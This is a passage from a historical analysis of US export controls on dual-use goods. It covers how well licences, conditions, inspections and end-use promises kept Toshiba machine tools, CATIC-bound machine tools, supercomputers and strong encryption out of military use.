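There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the machines helped the Soviets make quieter propellers. *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, draws on 1984 testimony by Admiral Watkins, then head of the US Navy. He said that the Navy could reliably find Soviet Victor III submarines by listening at low frequencies, where the beat of the propeller blades shows up. *The Third Battle* infers that Soviet designers had by then quietened the machinery but that the propellers still made the submarines detectable. The nine-axis machines let the Soviets cut highly curved blades that reduce this beat. The next class, Akula, had both quieter machinery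 and quieter propellers, and by the mid-1980s it could evade the American network of listening devices on the seabed.

The Soviet Union may have been able to make such propellers without Toshiba. An American specialist told the Washington Post that the real breakthrough was in the design. Norwegian and American experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, and Wicken notes that American yards still did much of this work manually. But finishing by hand is slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The Norwegian government's conclusion seems the most reasonable: the machines mattered mainly because they let the Soviets make good propellers in quantity. The sale probably gave the Soviet navy quieter propellers sooner and on more boats, as part of a trend that had begun long before.

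Estimates of the damage range from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. Bown cites $8 billion for new ways of tracking submarines. Pentagon officials whom Wrubel quotes thought the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to catch up.

All of these figures count what the United States might spend in response, and they depend on how much of the quieting of Soviet submarines is attributed to the machine tools. If all of it is, the damage includes the whole cost of the next generation of sonar and submarines. But if the Soviets would have made the same progress a few years later without the tools, only the added cost of responding sooner should count, and some of the American programmes were already under way. The acoustic data that could have settled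 how much the tools contributed were secret.

The Pentagon's export control office also had a reason to make the damage sound large. In early 1987 Congress was moving to loosen American controls on goods resold by allied countries, and the office wanted to keep them. Wicken describes how it used the case to argue that allies who could not guard their own technology were unlikely to protect American technology. The office's estimates were part of this campaign, though it may still have been right about the submarines.

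### McDonnell Douglas and CATIC

In the 1990s American officials tried a more careful kind of licence, which named both the site and the use. In 1992 the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for both military and civilian aviation. Two years later McDonnell Douglas asked to sell CATIC some machine tools from an Ohio plant that it was closing. The plant had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. In a 1996 review of the sale, GAO counted 19 machines that needed individual licences, ten of them five-axis.

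The buyer declared that the machines would make airliner parts at a CATIC Machining Center in Beijing that had not yet been built. CATIC was due to start construction in October 1994 and production 14 months later. Until then it would store the machines at its own expense.

This time officials did question the declaration. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the machines had more capacity than the 40 airliners required, and others in the Pentagon doubted that the machining centre was legitimate. The Commerce Department replied that the risk was low, because McDonnell Douglas staff would be at the centre for at least four years, the machines were 9 to 26 years old, and CATIC could buy similar or better ones elsewhere. Money was also a consideration. The machines were worth only about $5 million, but CATIC had written to McDonnell Douglas in 1993 that the purchase would have "a big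 influence" on the airliner programme, which was reportedly worth about $1 billion.

Several Pentagon offices first recommended refusal or raised strong objections. They eventually agreed to approval with conditions, which some officials thought was the best they could get because approval was likely anyway. The Commerce Department issued the licences on 14 September 1994, requiring CATIC to use the machines for the airliner programme and keep them in one place until the centre was ready. Two months later, McDonnell Douglas and CATIC cut the number of airliners to be built in China from 40 to 20, which reduced the declared need for the machines.

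CATIC never used the machine tools in Beijing. Some of the more sophisticated machines went to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles for the Chinese army as well as civilian products. A Commerce Department investigation found in late 1995 that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the export rules, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*.

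The conditions had some effect. Six weeks after the first report of the diversion, the Commerce Department suspended the licences for four machines that had not yet left the United States. McDonnell Douglas asked to keep the diverted machines at Nanchang for civilian production. The department refused but approved moving them to the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners. GAO found that the machines arrived there before anyone at Nanchang could misuse them.

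Officials had advantages here that they had lacked in Leningrad. The licence named an address, so they could recognise a violation without working out what the machines were making. Nobody had installed the machines yet, four more were still to come, and CATIC wanted the airliner programme to continue. Officials would have had much more trouble noticing if the machines had gone to Beijing and started cutting missile parts there. Even with these advantages, the department's enforcement office did not open a formal investigation until six months after the first report.

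GAO concluded in a 1995 report on exports to China that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that missile technology and dual-use goods stayed away from sensitive users. Officials at the Commerce and State Departments agreed.

### Refusals in Washington, approvals in Europe

The CATIC licences came six months after CoCom disbanded. Its former members still controlled exports of five-axis machines, but they no longer had to notify one another before a sale, and none could veto another's sale. Industry officials told GAO that Japanese, German and other companies were marketing advanced machine tools in China, which could not then mass-produce four- and five-axis machines to Western standards.

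According to *Wassenaar Failure*, a column in the trade magazine American Machinist, the United States turned down nearly half of the licence applications for machine tools for Chinese buyers in the mid to late 1990s, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The column also says that the Defense Department would refuse a customer a second machine identical to one it had bought the year before, in case the extra capacity went to military work. China got the machines it needed, and American manufacturers became known as unreliable suppliers.

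The column presents the American toolmakers' side, and refusal rates in two places are hard to compare because companies may not apply for sales they expect their government to block. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain, and it is what one would expect when Wassenaar members had not agreed that China was a threat. The Defense Department was right in principle to worry about extra capacity, as Nanchang had shown, but acting on that worry had little effect when a German supplier could sell the same capacity.

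### Locks, and the machines already in Russia

A condition about location is easier to enforce if a machine stops working when somebody moves it. Some manufacturers now build machine tools with a sensor that detects movement and locks the machine until the manufacturer unlocks it, which gives the company a chance to ask where the machine has gone. Such a lock would have suited the CATIC sale, because the buyer could have taken the machines to Nanchang but could not have run them there until the manufacturer unlocked them.

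A relocation lock would have been useless in Leningrad, because the sellers' own engineers set up the machines in the shipyard. It also can't stop a factory from switching from airliner parts to missile parts without moving. A buyer with good engineers and enough time may be able to replace the controller altogether. The lock therefore makes it technically harder to break a promise about where a machine is used, but not a promise about what it makes.

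Export controls imposed after political relations change do not disable machines that have already been sold. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 other governments restricted high-technology exports to Russia, as Bown notes. Such controls depend mostly on the destination, so a supplier does not have to decide whether a Russian customer makes tractors or tanks. But Russian factories, including weapons factories, had already been buying Western machine tools for years. Suppliers can withhold parts, software and repairs, which matters more for a complicated five-axis machine than for a simple lathe. They have less control over what a dealer in a third country passes on.

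### Machine tools and the four tests

A false declaration of a machine's specifications can be detected if someone checks. A brochure might have exposed the false claim in 1981 that the machines had only two axes, and an engineer at the port could have done so later. A false declaration of use is harder to detect, because an aircraft manufacturer has a believable need for five-axis machines whatever else it makes. Officials in 1994 still had good reasons for doubt, including a factory that did not exist and more capacity than the airliners needed. They had enough information to refuse the sale, but they did not agree that they should, and they approved it with conditions.

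After a sale, it was often possible to check where a machine tool was, but harder to check what it was used for. A large milling machine is hard to hide and awkward to move, so it is better suited to inspection than most dual-use goods. But finished parts leave the factory and leave little trace on the machine. An inspector in the Baltic shipyard would have recognised a propeller, and might have been able to tell from its size and shape that it was for a submarine. An inspector at a factory that made both airliners and fighters would have had to follow individual parts out of the door. The later discussion of audits returns to whether and how often American officials made such visits, and what they found.

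Suppliers have the most influence over how a machine is used in the first months, and they lose it gradually as the buyer learns to run and repair the machine. Japan and Norway cut off service to the Leningrad machines in 1987, when the shipyard had had some of them for more than three years and had trained its operators. It is unclear whether the machines then stopped, and King's College London notes that people later disputed where they were. At Nanchang, the Commerce Department got the machines moved because it acted before they were installed and while the buyer still wanted something.

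In the 1990s, a buyer could plainly get an ordinary five-axis machine elsewhere, but in 1981 few companies could build a machine the size of the MBP-110. This is probably why the Soviets went to so much trouble to get it. Without it, they would have had to keep finishing propellers by hand, so a refusal would have slowed production and left the Soviet navy with fewer propellers. Defenders of export controls hope for this kind of delay, but Japan would have had to refuse the sale to achieve it, because no condition on how the shipyard used the machines would have done so.

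## Did guards, licences or promises keep supercomputers in civilian use?

An inspector could guess what a giant milling machine in a submarine yard was cutting, but it is harder to tell what a supercomputer is used for, because its owner can forecast the weather and model a warhead on the same machine without moving it. The United States tried two ways of selling supercomputers for civilian use only. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, officials licensed a small number of large machines and could require the buyer to follow a security plan that limited who could log in and recorded what they ran. From January 1996, officials let manufacturers judge whether many of their customers were civilian, and most sales no longer needed a licence.

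Both systems rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from the hardware. MTOPS is only a rough guide to usefulness, because the speed of a real program also depends on memory, internal connections and software. In 1998, GAO rated a personal computer with Intel's 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS.

### Security plans for a few large machines

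The American company Cray Research introduced the first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies could make them by the early 1980s. In 1984 the two governments began to coordinate their export controls. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, argues that the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s, because the machines were large and few and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for a long time. In August 1985 American officials counted 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department, 65 in the United States and 44 abroad, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a declassified set of papers.

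*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) describes the strict security plan that applied to machines of 195 MTOPS or more. To prevent misuse, the buyer had to keep citizens of restricted countries away from the machine, control passwords tightly, run only approved programs, and keep the machine disconnected from networks and remote terminals. To detect misuse, staff had to store usage logs securely and inspect them daily, record how each program ran, and look for attempted break-ins.

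A computer is in one way easier to monitor than a lathe, because it can keep a record of every job. But Goodman and colleagues concede that the record is not enough to identify the problem a program is solving. It contains only the program's name, the user, the running time and the resources used. Their list of mainly civilian uses includes modelling the flow of air around vehicles, and the log entry would probably look much the same if the vehicle were a missile. Someone would have to understand the work to tell the difference, so Goodman and colleagues suggested that Western managers collect the logs on site, and that Western and Russian scientists share the machines and oversee them through a joint commission.

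These scientists wanted looser controls, and one of them headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. But they also proposed a way for a supplier to keep some influence after the sale. The supplier would start with a small machine and add processors, memory and software each year as long as the buyer kept its promises.

The plans also depended on somebody reading the records. GAO found in 1998 that licence conditions could require buyers to accept short-notice visits or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce Department officials said they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and no longer reviewed computer logs, though they might have done so in the past. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's responsibility, although GAO had shown almost 20 years earlier that the government kept poor track of exporters' reports.

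### Foreign scholars at American computers

Export controls applied to supercomputers sent abroad, but foreign scientists could also come to the United States to use them. In 1985 US agencies argued about what to do with visiting scholars from countries under CoCom controls, which included China and the Soviet bloc. According to State Department papers, such scholars had already spent "hundreds of hours" on American supercomputers because no policy forbade it. Some officials thought this was more than enough time for significant military or intelligence work, but the declassified papers contain no example of a scholar doing any.

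The lack of a rule at home was embarrassing because the United States had persuaded Japan to ban access by the same nationalities as a condition of foreign sales. Japan had already refused three dozen visa applications on these grounds. At a meeting on 12 August, the chair, Under Secretary of State William Schneider, told the agencies that they needed an equivalent rule at home.

For computers at universities and private companies, the agencies considered three options. They could use the visa process to keep these scholars off the machines. This would be simple for the computer centres, but it would end harmless scientific work and might lead other governments to restrict American scientists. They could make the same rule but allow case-by-case exceptions, which would mean more paperwork. Or they could allow indirect access, with each centre's managers screening the scholars' programs. The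 centres, and perhaps the government, would then know more about what the programs contained, but computer managers would become enforcement officers, and their job would be harder when users worked from remote terminals.

There seemed to be agreement that foreign scholars were unlikely to attempt military work if they believed someone would monitor them. The Bucy panel had been less hopeful, doubting that anyone could rely on safeguards. But the monitoring had to cover users at remote terminals. The working group had proposed physical security for every terminal. The National Science Foundation, which was about to fund four new university centres, replied that there were far too many and suggested protecting the smaller computers through which they connected. The meeting accepted the group's other security guidelines and sent the question of remote terminals back to it.

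Most agencies agreed to bar these scholars from government-owned machines, although the Energy Department and the White House science office asked to wait for a briefing. Officials at the meeting postponed a decision on university machines until they had consulted academics, to whom they would first propose a complete ban. The ban would have restricted users by nationality, which is easier to check than use because a visa officer can read a passport, while a computer centre would have to work out what each program was for.

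### India's two Crays

India's weather service bought a Cray to track the monsoon. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had failed to get access to it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach (1993) recounts the story in a Washington Post article, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*. Cray officials cited it as proof that the safeguards worked, but they were defending another sale and had an obvious interest in saying so. Indian newspapers, however, had published it as a complaint about American highhandedness, so they had little reason to exaggerate how well the restrictions worked. The report suggests that the access rules stopped engineers who asked openly, but it does not show whether anyone who already had a password ran a military program.

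The second Cray, which the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had ordered for $10 million, never left Wisconsin. US officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it out of nuclear weapons and missile work, and Johnston puts the licence review at four years. India gave up in December 1992. By then the machine's technology was 11 years old, and Cray, unable to find another buyer, was using the computer to test spare parts.

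Meanwhile India had spent about the same amount developing its own computer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available processors. A Param cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. Its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. This may overstate the Param's power. In 1998 US Energy Department officials believed that it ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, but India had not let them test it.

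Trade groups called the case a horror story. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned for tighter controls, said it vindicated American policy because India had been forced to do the work itself. Other defenders of the controls told Johnston the delay had postponed covert weapons work. But the second Cray would have come with safeguards, so the delay postponed weapons work only if those safeguards would have failed. If they would have worked as well as the monsoon computer's safeguards apparently did, the United States lost a sale and the chance to monitor the machine, and India gained a computer it could use in its nuclear programme without restrictions.

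### A computer for a secret site

In October 1995 experts from five US agencies voted against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray supercomputer to Israel's Ministry of Defense. The ministry wanted it for a secret site, where a Cray official said it would make and break codes. The experts worried that it could also help to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and no American would be able to check how it was used. Officials normally refused a sale to a country with suspected weapons programmes if they could not safeguard the computer.

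A few months later the government approved the sale. According to *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, an article in the Wisconsin Project's journal, the Risk Report, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan under the new export policy. Officials still had no access to the site and had learned nothing reassuring about it, but they had changed the rule that made its secrecy a reason to refuse the sale.

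The ministry also asked to upgrade an American computer it already had, from 1,335 to 2,596 MTOPS, and use it at the same site. US officials had another chance to refuse only because the ministry asked.

### Four tiers, and a seller who decides

Computer makers had complained for years that licensing was too slow for their business. A representative of Sun Microsystems, which made workstations (powerful desktop computers), told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of 18 months. The government raised the control threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. In January 1996 it raised the threshold to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried American officials.

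| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for buyers linked to the military or to weapons of mass destruction; above 7,000 for other civilian buyers |
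| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Always, and the government almost always refused |

In tier 3, exporters needed a licence to send a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a missile factory but not to a bank, so they had to decide which kind of buyer they had. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do this, especially in China, where only the US government might know who was behind a customer.

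The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. Over the same period, annual exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300, although the earlier figure is based on a slightly lower threshold. Most of the machines sold under the new rules went to close allies. China received 77 between January 1996 and September 1997, and India 19, all without individual licences.

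Exporters had to report who received each computer and what it was for, and GAO found the records inconsistent. One company collected end-use statements from its resellers instead of the end users, and listed "resale" as the end use of several machines. Another told GAO that it sold to foreign companies that resold the computers to customers it did not know. Better records were possible, since a third company's contracts required resellers to get a statement from the final buyer.

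### The Russian weapons laboratories

In October 1996 the US government was considering whether to let Hewlett-Packard sell a powerful computer to Russia's atomic energy ministry. It eventually refused, and also rejected a similar application from IBM. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics, without a licence, for the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory. He boasted that they were ten times as fast as any computer previously available in Russia.

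According to press reports, the machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, so Silicon Graphics needed a licence to sell them to a weapons laboratory but not to a civilian institute. Edward McCracken, the company's head, said Russian officials had told the company the computers were for environmental science. The buyer had used the laboratory's formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. McCracken called the company naive and admitted serious errors of judgement.

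Silicon Graphics could easily have checked the buyer. Johnston notes that the Commerce Department had listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility in a 1995 handbook for exporters, and that the institute's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. Milhollin doubted that the company was innocent, and argued that exporters under these rules made money by not looking closely at their buyers. Even if Silicon Graphics was innocent, it had less reason to look up the buyer than a licensing officer would have had.

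The declared use might have been true, since a weapons laboratory can run environmental models. The sale was illegal because of who the buyer was, which made the case simpler than if prosecutors had needed to show what the computers were calculating. Even so, it came to light because a minister bragged. Milhollin told Congress that Americans would probably not have known about the sales otherwise.

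IBM was also caught, and its subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law over 17 computers that had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The court imposed the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 for each violation. As of January 1998, the Justice Department was still investigating Silicon Graphics.

### The 1998 law

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. The Risk Report's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, which includes the text, says the idea came from the Wisconsin Project, which had wanted licences for every such sale. Congress passed a weaker compromise. From February 1998 exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials from five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter had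 to apply for a licence. The Commerce Department also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

GAO studied the results in 1999. In a little over 13 months, companies gave notice of 938 proposed exports, more than half of them to China. Officials let 828 go ahead, objected to 101 and returned nine as incomplete. Of the 101 exports that then needed a licence, they approved 16 and refused six. They returned the other 79 applications without a decision, often because information about the user was missing, which effectively blocked the sales. Some exporters got around this by sending a computer that performed just below 2,000 MTOPS.

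Most of the objections concerned the buyers' connections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for example, objected to 29 exports to Chinese telecommunications organisations, which its officials said had close ties to the army. A computer company could hardly have learned of such ties from a customer's order. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had previously received American supercomputers without a licence. The Commerce Department pointed out that the nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports, and GAO replied that they showed the process was working. The small share is reassuring about most of the earlier buyers, but it excludes any the agencies had no information about.

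### What the inspectors could see

The figures for visits cover a different period, the 12 months after the president signed the law in November 1997. American companies shipped 390 of these computers to tier 3 countries in those 12 months, and Commerce Department inspectors had verified 104 of them by the time the department reported to Congress.

China accounted for most of the gap. Inspectors had verified about half of the computers in other countries but only one of the 191 in China, because China allowed no visits until June 1998. It then agreed to an arrangement that was not legally binding and did not cover earlier shipments. Another 82 computers arrived after the agreement but without the Chinese end-user certificate required for a visit. GAO testified to Congress in 2000 that China also treated requests for visits as non-binding, insisted that its own ministry do the checking, and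 allowed no visits after a computer had been in the country for six months.

The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but this count excluded the worst result, which came from a check not yet considered complete. In that check, inspectors had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, and the department had opened an investigation. Inspectors suspected diversion of only two of the roughly one hundred machines they checked, but they had not visited most of the computers, and Chinese officials had kept them away from the largest group.

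The inspectors had sensible instructions for detecting a computer that had moved or that somebody unexpected controlled. They had to note the serial number and any upgrades, ask who had remote access and why, and consider whether the security was too strict for a commercial site. They could also look for signs that an army owned or ran the site.

GAO concluded in 1998 that officials' visits to exported supercomputers, as traditionally conducted, established only that the computer was there, not how it was being used. Specialists at the Energy Department's laboratories said that a computer's use was easy to hide, and the visiting officials had received no computer-specific training. An expert could learn more by examining the data inside the machine, but GAO called that costly and intrusive. A bank, for example, would have good reason to refuse a foreign government's request to read its files.

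### Ordinary chips overtook the limits

In July 1999 the government raised the tier 3 threshold for civilian buyers from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, and in February 2000 it raised it again to 20,000. It also announced increases for military buyers, first from 2,000 to 6,500 and then to 12,500. The law still required a visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, so inspectors had to visit computers that no longer needed a licence. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, had predicted in 1997 that the law's absurdity would soon become obvious.

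American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which a Russian or Chinese military buyer could now import without a licence. In his 1999 report to Congress, the president conceded that computers in the newly released range had militarily significant uses, but argued that they were too widely available to control.

One reason was the speed of ordinary chips. The thresholds for military buyers that took effect in January 2000 were based on a forecast of what machines with four and eight Intel Pentium processors could do that July. Computers that fast were about to become ordinary office servers, so regulators would have had to ask thousands of harmless buyers about their intentions to find the few dangerous ones.

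The other reason was clustering, in which many ordinary computers each work on part of a calculation and the results are combined over a network. Goodman and colleagues describe how a cluster of IBM workstations replaced a Cray at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Software for running one program across a cluster was free. By GAO's simple arithmetic, five Pentium II computers together matched the 2,000-MTOPS threshold, and about 17 matched the 7,000-MTOPS one.

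That arithmetic exaggerates what a cluster could do. Some calculations divide easily, but in others the parts constantly depend on one another's results, and the network slows everything down. Goodman and colleagues also warned that good software for large parallel machines took years of work, and thought that governments could still control that software. So a cluster was not an easy substitute for a supercomputer, especially for a buyer without skilled programmers. But it was a serious problem for a rule based on MTOPS, because every computer in the cluster could cross the border below the threshold. Nobody sold the finished supercomputer, so no supplier could ask the buyer what it was for.

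Buyers could also upgrade a single machine after purchase. Johnston cites a report from June 1997 that China had hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS, because buyers had ordered them at about 1,900 and added processor boards. When GAO asked US agencies about this in 1998, they offered no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American machine in violation of the rules. The 1997 report may still have been right, since the government had little means of detecting upgrades. GAO suggested that officials judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach, or have manufacturers alter machines for tier 3 countries so that nobody could upgrade them.

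The value of faster computers to a weapons programme depended on how advanced the programme already was. An Energy Department study in 1998 found that personal computers were adequate for a new nuclear state's simple designs. Faster machines would help China most, particularly if a ban stopped all test explosions, and could help India and Pakistan, which had data from their tests that May. So limits on computing power were least useful against the newest nuclear programmes, which many people worried about most.

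### Could a buyer go elsewhere?

The 1996 thresholds rested mainly on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from researchers at Stanford University. The researchers concluded that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and impossible to control, and that the same would be true at 7,000 by 1997. GAO found no data in the study to support this. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 if everything below 4,000 was already impossible to control.

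GAO reported in a 1998 companion study that foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow American rules, dominated overseas sales. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but two had sold nothing to tier 3 countries and the third gave figures only by region. A German company had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had similar controls, and China, India and Russia made only small numbers of weaker machines. American companies could not name any sale in a tier 3 country that they had lost to a foreign rival.

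The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in global markets. It argued that worldwide availability mattered, regardless of who made the computers. When GAO asked for evidence of the foreign manufacturers it had in mind, the department supplied no documents. GAO also noted that the department had told Congress that same year to set control levels "above foreign availability".

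GAO had the better evidence about finished supercomputers. In 1998, a buyer looking for one from a company outside American control would have had few suppliers to choose from. The lack of lost sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies could already sell civilian buyers computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence and had little reason to lose those sales. The Commerce Department was closer to the truth about computing power, which a buyer could assemble from parts. By 2000 GAO itself agreed that the parts were becoming more available and that the United States did not generally control them. Most of the parts came from American companies. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already said in 1998 that the United States helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and their components.

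### Which kind of buyer could a supplier still influence?

The price of a computer affected how closely anyone could supervise it. The buyer of a $10 million Cray could afford daily checks of its logs and somebody to guard the passwords, and the manufacturer expected to work with the buyer for years. The same supervision would have made little sense for a workstation that cost tens of thousands of dollars. American companies exported 25 supercomputers to tier 3 countries in fiscal year 1995 and 171 in fiscal year 1997, not counting smaller machines that buyers could link together.

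Cheaper computers also needed less maintenance. Goodman and colleagues observed that Western workstations ran for months without it, and that users replaced faulty microprocessors instead of repairing them. Older models passed into a second-hand market that nobody could control. A manufacturer that learned of a forbidden use could still refuse to repair a Cray, which might persuade its owner to stop, but the owner of a cluster could buy another processor from someone else.

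## Could strong encryption be sold to banks and to nobody else?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks use it to protect payments, but criminals and foreign armies can use the same programs to hide their plans. Unlike a Cray, encryption software needs no repairs that its manufacturer could refuse, and anyone with one copy can make more for free. In the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted to keep reading as many as possible, while American software companies wanted to sell encryption around the world. US officials tried to satisfy both by letting selected foreign customers have strong encryption and limiting everyone else to a weak version.

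### What a key length means

A key is a number, and its length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in it. An eavesdropper who knows the encryption method can try one key after another until the scrambled text becomes readable. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key this way takes, on average, 65,536 times as many tries as finding a 40-bit key.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's study of US policy. The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long it would have needed to try every key.

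| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | About 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | About 340 trillion trillion trillion | About 13 trillion trillion years |

Many computers can share the work of searching for a key. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997), a programmer's guide to his own encryption program, lists several public contests to find keys. In early 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. That June, volunteers found a 56-bit key after about four months with tens of thousands of computers. So by 1997 a 40-bit key gave little protection against anyone with a university's resources, and a government could probably break a 56-bit key if it cared enough. A 128-bit key was safe from this kind of search.

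### Exceptions to a ban

US law put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, and until 1983 American companies needed an individual State Department licence for every encryption export. Officials then began to make exceptions for products, uses and customers they considered harmless. The table gives the main steps, from the National Research Council study and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

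| Date | What became easier to export | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| By 1990 | Products that only check identities or detect tampering | No ability to hide messages |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Two approved algorithms, which users could not change |
| October 1996 | Products with key recovery, at any key length; 56-bit products without it | For the 56-bit products, a promise to develop key recovery within two years |
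| May 1997 | Strong encryption for financial transactions | One review; for general-purpose products, a promise to develop key recovery and a two-year limit |
| 1998 | 56-bit products for almost anyone; any key length for insurers, health organisations, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of US companies | One review; limits on use for merchants; no embargoed countries |
| January 2000 | Any key length for private customers, and for governments too if the product was a retail one | One review; reports on exports above 64 bits; none to seven states on the US list of terrorism sponsors |

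The export rules exempted products that check identities but cannot hide messages, because such products are no use for secret communication. This exemption was hard to apply because the same algorithm can often do both jobs. Kerberos, a program that checks who is logging in to a computer, could also encrypt the connection. Most websites that distributed Kerberos removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, including the code it needed to check identities. One company told the committee that it had dropped every security feature of this kind from a product, although the rules allowed some of them.

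The 40-bit rule was a list-based control and was easy to administer. A company encrypted test data with a key from the State Department, and officials checked the result. The committee could find no analysis behind the number 40, which was probably a political compromise. The rules also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that computers use to agree on a secret key, and that limit caused problems long after the rules ended.

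Software made only for banking could already use keys of any length. Officials accepted that the world's financial system was worth protecting, and banks were the main customers for encryption when the exemption began. Officials also usually licensed stronger encryption for banks' internal communications and for American-controlled companies abroad. But these categories were unwritten, and a seller often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. One multinational had trouble installing encryption at an office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders then apparently copied the multinational's computer files.

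Resale caused a similar problem. The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, told the committee about an American company that could not sell encryption products to a European firm because the firm also resold to customers that were not financial institutions. Officials could check that a buyer was a bank, but a reseller might sell to customers of any kind.

### A spare key for the police

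The US government could not tell what people used encryption for unless it could read their messages. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones, which would let the authorities obtain a stored copy of the key. Almost every written comment on the proposed standard opposed it, according to the National Research Council. The government adopted it anyway in 1994, but as a voluntary standard.

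In October 1996 the Clinton administration used export rules to promote the same idea. It moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and offered easier export to companies that built in key recovery, which lets a third party retrieve a user's key, for example when police have legal authority to request it. Officials would not need to judge a buyer's purpose at the time of sale, because they could investigate it later. Supercomputer security plans had relied on a similar idea, but a recovered key would reveal the message itself, not just a log entry.

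Criminals would prefer a product without a spare key, and foreign companies might hesitate to buy a product with one if American police could obtain the key. Business, consumer and privacy groups objected that nobody had settled who would hold the keys and who could access the messages. In 1998 the administration stopped requiring makers of 56-bit products to promise to develop key recovery, and it later stopped using export rules to promote key recovery.

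### Why officials trusted banks

When the Commerce Department relaxed the rules for banks in 1997, it did not require key recovery in products made specifically for financial transactions because, it said, banks had legal duties to meet and had consistently given the authorities access to transaction information in response to lawful requests. Encryption between a bank and its customer hides a message from someone tapping the line, but not from the bank, so the police could get the records from the bank without a copy of the encryption key.

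Banks were unusually good candidates for an exemption. They were licensed and supervised, so officials could easily tell whether a customer was a bank. They also kept records of what the encryption was protecting, so officials could check how it was being used, which inspectors could not do by looking at a supercomputer.

These advantages shrank as the list of customers grew. A health organisation may keep good records, but it has different legal duties from a bank, and almost anyone can open an online shop. The use that officials wanted to allow was becoming nearly universal. The National Research Council committee had foreseen this in 1996, when it pointed out that electronic commerce would soon put financial information into routine messages between all kinds of businesses.

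### A lock inside the browser

The banking exemption was harder to apply to web browsers, because people used the same program to reach their bank and every other site. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the main browsers, solved this by building the restriction into the software.

Browsers and websites protected their connections with a protocol called SSL. At the start of a connection, the two computers chose the strongest encryption method they both supported. Export versions of browsers normally offered only 40-bit keys. From 1997, browser companies shipped export versions that also contained 128-bit encryption, switched off by default.

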